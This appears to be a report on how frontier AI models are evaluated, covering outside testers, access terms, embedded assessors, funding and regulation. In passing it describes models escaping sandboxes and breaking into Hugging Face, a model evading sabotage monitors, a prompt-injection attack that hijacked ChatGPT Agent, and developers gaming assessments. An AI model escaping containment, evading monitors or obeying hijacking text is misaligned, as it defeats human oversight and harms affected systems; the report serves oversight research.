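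OpenAI also automates some of the adversarial work by having teams of its strongest models constantly try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. The company also monitors models during training and evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

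On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The model was already online when the alert came, but a result within 15 minutes can still change a training run in progress, which no report from a red-teaming campaign could do.

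OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new monitor. The monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This result is encouraging, but the test somewhat favored the monitor because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what it needed to catch.

A monitor can also become less reliable with each new model. When OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage company systems, the model sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent kind of alert, and it was generally better at evading monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Before each safety review, a developer could therefore ask a small team of experts to spend a week trying to get harmful actions past the monitor, since the company will rely on it until the next review.

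## Who tests frontier models and what access they get

Developers run most of the tests on their own models but also bring in outside testers, who may have skills the developer lacks and less reason to want a good score. How much outside testers can learn depends on their access as well as their skill, and the terms of access changed a lot in autumn 2026.

### Government institutes, nonprofits and companies

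Government institutes can draw on national security expertise that most companies lack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI specialists investigated ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July 2025. They found two new security flaws, which at first looked useless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with hostile text that took over the agent. This let them control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. ChatGPT Agent would probably have passed a fixed test of either flaw alone.

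Nonprofits have gone furthest in working inside the companies. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is best known for a standard set of software tasks, but its published updates for 2026 list only two pre-release model evaluations, alongside four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two three-week attempts to defeat companies' internal monitoring. Apollo Research specialises in deception and sabotage. In its July 2026 tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared the model with earlier OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Transluce, another nonprofit, makes Docent, the transcript-searching program that exposed many faults on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

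Among the companies, Scale AI and Vals AI are best known for reusable tests. Scale AI helped to write Humanity's Last Exam, and Vals AI ranks models on professional work such as law and finance. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic expects Accenture to contribute its knowledge of how businesses use AI (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

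Most of the leading evaluators therefore do both kinds of work.

| Evaluator | Reusable work | Bespoke work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Inspect and its hacking exercises | Expert attacks on safeguards |
| CAISI | Tests of hacking, biology and chemistry | Attacks on particular products |
| METR | Software tasks that it runs on many models | Investigations inside companies |
| Apollo Research | Scenarios that tempt a model to deceive | A four-month assessment inside OpenAI |
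| Transluce | Docent | Investigations of incidents |
| Gray Swan | Benchmarks made from contest attacks | Contests and private red-teaming |

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly contributes shared testing guidance.

### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. They call for different kinds of test.

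Confirmation means checking a result that the developer has already reported. A standard test suits this best, because if the evaluator changes the tasks or the scaffold, nobody can tell whether a different score means the developer made a mistake. The evaluator also needs the same version of the model and the developer's exact settings.

Outside testing can check whether a developer's conclusions are robust, meaning that they hold when someone else uses a different method. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outside teams apply their own methods to questions such as whether the model could work alone for long periods or evade oversight, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Some of those methods were standard tests, including METR's software tasks, so a test that is routine for the evaluator can still give the developer independent evidence.

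Supplementation adds knowledge that the developer doesn't have, and usually requires bespoke work. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent is an example, because it required people who understood both ordinary computer security and the hijacking of AI agents.

### What each level of access makes testable

| Access | What evaluators can test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What a customer or criminal could do with it | CAISI's attack on the released ChatGPT Agent |
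| Early access | Problems that the developer can still fix before launch | Early checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model |
| A version without safeguards | The full extent of a dangerous ability | The "helpful-only" models that the UK institute requests |
| Internal models and raw reasoning | Models that only employees use, and the thinking behind their actions | METR's assessment of four companies |
| Internal documents | Whether the developer's public account matches its private evidence | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports |
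| Embedded staff | How the company trains and monitors its models | METR's team at Anthropic |

OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it gave outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Comparing them lets an evaluator see whether a worrying behaviour grew or shrank during the last stage of development.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI act against their developers' wishes. For the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, which public products usually hide or summarise. METR could not have assessed this risk by testing the public products, because the companies' own staff were using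 stronger models.

A reusable platform needs little of this access. To run 500 hacking tasks, an evaluator needs only to be able to prompt the model, preferably a version without safeguards. Internal documents and interviews mostly help bespoke work, because an evaluator may find something in one company's records that raises a question nobody would have thought to ask about another company.

### Keeping secrets safe

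Deep access to models makes an evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. In two security incidents in 2026, attackers stole a METR key to models that were already public, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but losing a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more serious.

Companies also worry that evaluators will pass secrets to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters reporting, lists two precautions under discussion in October 2026. Company employees could watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Monitoring might discourage staff from speaking frankly. The restriction would reduce leaks, but few people are qualified for this work, and an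 evaluator who has seen only one company's safeguards cannot compare them with a rival's.

OpenAI set tight conditions for an earlier trial. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they were accompanied on site and used company devices that never left the building.

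Such rules also affect which methods an evaluator can use. An evaluator who must work on the company's machines may be unable to bring its own platform, and would then have to rebuild its tests or borrow the developer's. Transluce negotiated the right to use some of its own tools and evaluations at OpenAI. Other evaluators should ask for the same right, because without it they may have to check a company's tests with that company's software.

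### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR access close to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

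Evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though the company says it will generally try to share such details when a question really depends on them. The team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers with other Anthropic projects cannot see its work.

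METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Evaluator's tier | Access | Right to publish |
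|---|---|---|
| One (SecureBio) | A narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Two | More internal information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly dispute |
| Three (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier two |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

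Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what an outside evaluator needs, including expertise, independence (for example, owning no shares in the company it assesses), sufficient access and the freedom to publish. SecureBio's arrangement does not meet the last requirement. A trial period is understandable with a new partner, but readers of a favourable SecureBio review should know that Anthropic could have blocked publication of an unfavourable one.

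Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair for access, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR's independence therefore depends partly on Anthropic wanting to avoid the embarrassment of ending it.

Two people familiar with the talks over publication terms told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. One of them said Anthropic had softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

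### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* divides the work among the four organisations that signed agreements with the company in November 2026.

| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Two assessments, narrower than METR had proposed |
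| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they train | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The subjects come largely from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire is an interpretability company, meaning it studies a model's internal activity as well as its answers.

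Apollo's plan shows why ordinary testing would not be enough. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

- Training did not reward the models for subverting their developers.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Evaluators with enough prompts and skill could test the claim about evaluations and red-teaming from outside OpenAI. To check what training rewarded, Apollo needs the training data and records of how OpenAI intervened. To check what happened during internal use, Apollo needs access to the monitoring system and the behaviour that system flagged.

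OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

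Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access terms in unusual detail. They cover a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined, a simple protection that every evaluator could adopt.

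Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, since the models in both of OpenAI's July incidents were internal. The complete findings, including those about internal models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

These terms are better than those of the summer trial in one respect, because Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers when redactions affected their conclusions. In that trial, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on its monitoring, published only a broad summary, and had no right to disclose what OpenAI redacted.

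Critics compared the programme with Sam Altman's promise in September to give evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance.

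Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors will investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. A company can reasonably screen assessors for security risks, but choosing which employees they may interview is harder to defend, because the most useful witness may be someone the company wants to keep from them.

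Short visits also limit how much material investigators can analyze themselves. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood had six days on site, over three visits, to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. More time might have produced better evidence than access to more documents would have.

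### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals raised public questions about whether employees will speak freely to evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who denied sharing company secrets, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.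 Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI, by contrast, said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three described in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

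Neither side has published evidence of what the three fired employees shared with METR, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute. Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. Five weeks later, the company named METR as one of its four assessors.

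The dismissals could still discourage staff from talking, whichever account is right. Employees who don't know what they were allowed to say will probably say much less than the rules permit. A written rule on what employees may tell an embedded assessor would help, and so would private interviews, which METR asked developers in October to allow.

### A finding that no benchmark run could produce

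METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic is the best example so far of what deep access can add. Anthropic gave METR internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, and let it interview employees. This project was separate from the embedded team's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did before October 2025, and that most of the acceleration is due to AI.

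Anthropic keeps an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Stored scores from older models made this estimate possible.

But an outsider with the same tests could not have repeated it, because the recent scores came partly from models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Scores also could not have explained the acceleration, so METR had to look at how much computing Anthropic used for training. It was confident that faster growth in computing was not the cause. It also studied how researchers worked.

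The employees' own estimates were the least reliable evidence. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the employees overestimated how much AI helped or other parts of the research limited its effect. Both are likely, and METR was right not to base its main conclusion on these estimates.

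METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and said that the public report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

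Readers can check very little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. He argued in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the acceleration would give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

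That is a serious argument, although the information is also commercially valuable and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. METR's right to describe the redactions reduces the problem. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on its judgement. Anthropic also did not redact the criticism of its risk report, which suggests it did not redact simply to remove bad news. A second evaluator with access to the same evidence could check METR's reasoning without making anything public.

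### How much assurance current practice gives

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, proposes a scale called AI Assurance Levels. The levels describe how confident an outsider can be in an auditor's conclusions, given what the auditor saw and for how long.

Level 1 is an audit of a system over a limited period, with limited access, much like the outside testing that developers already arranged at the time. Higher levels require deeper access and more sustained work. At Level 4, auditors would continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Governments could rely on such an audit to enforce a treaty.

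SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra fit Level 1, as do most red-teaming campaigns and nearly all benchmark runs by outsiders. OpenAI's November agreements go further and will let assessors see training records and internal models. But the company still controls much of what they see, so a cautious rating for the agreements would be only a little above Level 1. METR's team at Anthropic probably comes closest to Level 2, because its members can follow a question from one document or employee to the next without asking permission each time.

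No current practice approaches Level 4. An embedded evaluator reads the company's logs on the company's computers and would have difficulty noticing if someone had removed a file. More tests would not help with that. Auditors would need independent ways to check that the records are complete, such as comparing the computing a company paid for with the training runs it disclosed.

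## Who pays for outside evaluation and what can be pooled

Deeper access takes more of an evaluator's time, which somebody has to pay for. A shared test costs a lot to build and little to reuse, so everyone has a reason to wait for someone else to build it. A red-teaming campaign has a client who will pay, but that client may also influence the result.

### Why too few people build shared tests

Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good, because everyone needs it and nobody has enough reason to build it alone. Suppose six developers would each gain $100,000 from the 500 hacking tasks in the earlier example, after paying to run them. The tasks cost $300,000 to write. Together the developers would gain $600,000, but any one of them would lose $200,000 by writing the tasks alone. If n users each gain v from a test that costs F to build, the test is worth building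 when

nv > F,

but a single user will build it only when v > F. With six users and a cost of $300,000, a test worth between $50,000 and $300,000 to each of them should exist, and probably won't unless they share the cost.

Upkeep has the same problem. In October 2025, Inspect Evals, a public library of more than 200 tests, received a $20,000 grant through the funding site Manifund, less than it would cost to replace a tenth of the 500 hacking tasks.

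Users also pay repeatedly for the same runs. Hugging Face describes how a developer pays to run a benchmark, an academic group pays to reproduce part of it, an auditor pays again and a journalist pays to spot-check the result. These groups rarely make the individual answers available to the next team.

Red-teaming campaigns mostly avoid this problem because a report on one model is worth most to that model's developer. But the developer also chooses the testers, sets the scope and decides whether to hire them again. A small firm that depends on one developer for much of its income may hesitate to deliver a report that would delay a launch.

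### Fees, donations and government budgets

| Source of money | What it favours | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Developer fees | Campaigns on the developer's own models | The evaluator wants to be hired again |
| Philanthropy | Shared tools and public research | Donors may have views about AI, or shares in AI companies |
| Government budgets | Platforms, and campaigns that need secret information | Governments also want their AI industries to succeed |
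| A pooled levy | Either, depending on who runs the fund | Companies may influence the fund |

Developer fees can also support reusable tools. Gray Swan, for example, offers the same automated attacker to any developer. But a seller has little reason to give such a tool away, so outsiders may be unable to check it. Fees are also only one way an evaluator can become dependent on a developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators may own shares in a company they assess or later take jobs there.

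Donors have paid for much of the shared work. RAND (2024) announced about $38 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, for RAND and METR to build evaluation tools that all frontier developers could use. The money was also meant to pay for tests of each new generation of models.

METR has grown quickly on donations. It received $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which summarises its tax filing. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Commitments can cover several years, so this figure is not directly comparable with a year's income.

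More money does not immediately produce more evaluators. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from those companies. Barnes wrote in a fundraising post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that several developers provided free access even when METR was not evaluating a particular model. A developer that dislikes a report could withdraw this help, so METR would be more independent if donors also paid for its tokens.

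Donors can have conflicts of interest too. A widely read post alleged in 2026 that METR's funding ultimately depends on a donor whose foundation holds Anthropic shares. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it, so it remains unproved. But a ban on donations from developers' employees does not exclude donations from outside shareholders. Evaluators could disclose such conflicts by publishing their large donors' known holdings in AI companies.

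Dependence on one donor is a separate risk. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, had received $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025. Even a donor with no stake in any AI company can influence what gets measured by choosing which subjects to fund.

Government money is steadier in Britain than in the United States. DSIT, the department that runs the UK AI Security Institute, allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and plans to give it £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). If inflation were 2 per cent a year, the last £60 million budget would buy about 6 per cent less than the first. The cost of testing the best models has been rising much faster than 2 per cent a year.

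The US institute, CAISI, has far less. Congress allocated it $10 million for the 2026 budget year, out of $55 million for AI work at its parent agency, NIST, according to a letter from House members (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill* quotes the wording as "up to $10,000,000", so this is a ceiling. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, Britain plans to spend nearly eight times as much. CAISI's whole budget would pay for 125 of the $80,000 campaigns in the earlier example, with nothing left for salaries, software or writing tests.

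That budget could change considerably from year to year. The administration's 2027 request again proposed cuts at NIST, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, although Congress had largely rejected such cuts the year before. A discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would instead authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Congress would still have to approve the spending later. H.R. 8516, a House bill reproduced on Bill Sponsor, would establish CAISI in law, also subject to later funding.

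A government institute can spread the cost of a test over many companies' models and give the software away, as Britain did with Inspect. But its independence is limited, because the government may want the country's AI companies to grow, and an institute without legal powers needs those companies' goodwill to get early access to their models.

### A common fund and the lesson of Enron

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to break the link between a developer and the people who assess it. Each leading company would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate each contribution at $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, decide who qualifies as an assessor, and choose and pay the assessors. It would also replace a company's assessors after a set period to prevent them from becoming too close to the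 company.

If six companies took part, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million a year, enough to pay for both platforms and campaigns. The fund would also solve much of the public-good problem. The companies could split the $300,000 cost of the hacking tasks at $50,000 each, and the fund would benefit directly whenever it reused them.

Under a levy based on capital spending, a developer that rents much of its computing could owe less than one that builds its own data centres, even if both train equally powerful models. A charge on computing used for training, whether owned or rented, would be fairer.

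The main argument for the fund comes from financial auditing. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client.

Enron is good evidence that financial dependence can corrupt an audit, but weaker evidence for a common fund, because the United States still let companies pay their own auditors after the collapse. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, put independent board members in charge of hiring auditors, and created a regulator to inspect auditors' work. Listed companies fund that regulator through a compulsory fee. The closest parallel in AI would therefore be a levy that pays someone to check the evaluators, while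 developers continue to hire them.

There is still a good case for going further with AI and having someone other than the developer choose the evaluator. This matters more in AI than in financial auditing because AI evaluators have few settled standards. Financial auditors work to detailed accounting standards, and an inspector can check their work against them afterwards. A friendly AI evaluator has more room to choose an easy test, and nobody can easily show that the choice was wrong.

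Koivula and Tlaie also cite the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. Inspectors could reuse most of a checklist because boilers had much in common, but a new frontier model may have abilities that no checklist covers. If a fund paid only for standard inspections, those abilities would go untested.

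A fund would also not remove every source of influence over evaluators. They might come to depend on the fund instead of on one developer, since it could be their largest customer. Companies could stop contributing after a bad report unless a law required them to pay, and they would still control access, as Anthropic does with METR.

### Sharing results instead of money

Evaluators can also pool results they have already paid for. Every Eval Ever, a shared record format and public repository created by Batzner and colleagues, had collected more than 200,000 results by May 2026, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The results had arrived in 31 different formats. Contributors can post a score on the model's Hugging Face page with a link to the full record, as EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains.

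Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in the repository would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting repeated runs or the extra cost of agent tests. Sharing these results saves money only when somebody would otherwise have paid to reproduce them. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more money than every method of shortening tests combined. This seems too strong, because using a result twice halves the cost per user, and shortened agent tests already save about that much. But sharing doesn't require removing any tasks.

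Many of the records lack details that a later user would need. The same model can give different answers when different services run it, yet 98 per cent of results in the repository do not identify the service. In an average that weights the 31 formats equally, only 23 per cent of records include the temperature setting. The repository accepts incomplete records so that it can include older results. This is reasonable for studying broad trends, but a developer should not rely on such a record to decide whether a new model is more dangerous than an old one.

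Individual answers can reveal problems that total scores can hide. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests and compared the answers with the official records. On one test, the official records contained only blank answers from a model called Pythia, which therefore scored zero. The rerun produced real answers and a low score. On another test, the two runs used different questions, although both followed the same instructions.

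Complete logs also contain the test questions, so publishing the logs could ruin a private test. Every Eval Ever keeps individual answers in a separate, optional file, so an evaluator can publish the score and settings and share the questions and answers only with reviewers it trusts. Someone must still pay for the first test of a new model, because it has no stored results to reuse.

### One test for several governments

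In February 2025, Scale AI and the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI) agreed to develop tests together. Under the terms published by Scale AI, developers of any size could have a model tested once and share the results with a network of government institutes. The government would help design the benchmarks, which might cover mathematics, reasoning and programming, and Scale would run them.

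Governments could save money by sharing test results. At $30,000 per model, as in the earlier example, six governments that each ran the hacking test on the same model would spend $180,000 in total. If they all accepted one result, they would spend $30,000. They would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, since each could apply its own threshold to the score.

Such an arrangement favours standard tests, because governments can accept each other's results only if they know exactly what the tester did. It would be harder to extend to red-teaming campaigns, whose findings depend on the testers' skill and often on secret information. Mistakes would also do more harm, because if six institutes rely on one faulty run, none has an independent result that might expose it.

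The agreement had two other weaknesses. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that testing was voluntary and that developers could choose whether to share their results, so a developer could keep bad scores private. If each test were registered before it started, institutes would know when a result was missing. FedScoop also notes that Scale's main business is providing training data for AI, so developers it tests could also be its customers. An institute could reduce that conflict of interest by repeating a random sample of Scale's tests itself.

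### What laws and voluntary agreements require

Koivula and Tlaie note that the code of practice for the EU AI Act sets out when a company needs an independent assessment. The Act itself requires both standardised and adversarial testing, so European rules create demand for both approaches and for outsiders to do some of the work.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for something closer to a tailored assessment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promises to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump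 and Industry Leaders*). An auditor usually has to test a monitor by trying to get something past it, and every company has different monitors.

Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and a company that wants an easy assessment can look for a lenient one.

In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start before the standards exist. That could be useful if they help write demanding standards, but they would then be judging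 controls they had helped design. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, so meeting it would not by itself show that anyone is checking the company's models.

Congress had three larger proposals before it in early December, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would probably encourage different kinds of testing:

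- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. This favours standard tests, because a regulator needs to treat applicants alike and defend its decisions.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which favours tailored work.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it gives developers less reason to prepare for one particular test.

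### Whether a required test invites tuning

A required test gives developers a much stronger reason to tune their models to it than a public leaderboard does, because failing could delay a product worth billions of dollars. The good record of old machine-learning contests therefore offers limited reassurance. Keeping the questions private would help, but the developer of a closed model could still save them during the test.

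*Double Blind Evals*, a technical report discussed in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), describes an attempt by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and his colleagues to protect both the evaluator's questions and the company's model. They ran a live evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old Google model. If the method also works on the largest models, a regulator could reuse private questions for longer.

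Repeated attempts are a simpler way to beat a requirement. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20 per cent chance of passing an assessment by luck. If its developer can try five times and report only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

The same calculation applies if the developer hires five independent evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report. Developers can therefore still game tailored assessments, by shopping for an evaluator rather than training on the test.

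Regulators can make it harder for developers to skew evaluation results. They could fix the procedure, including the number of attempts and the token budget, while drawing fresh questions from a private pool for each model. They could also require developers to disclose every assessment they commission, including those they abandon. For bespoke red-teaming, someone other than the developer could assign the evaluator, as the proposed Assessment Fund would.
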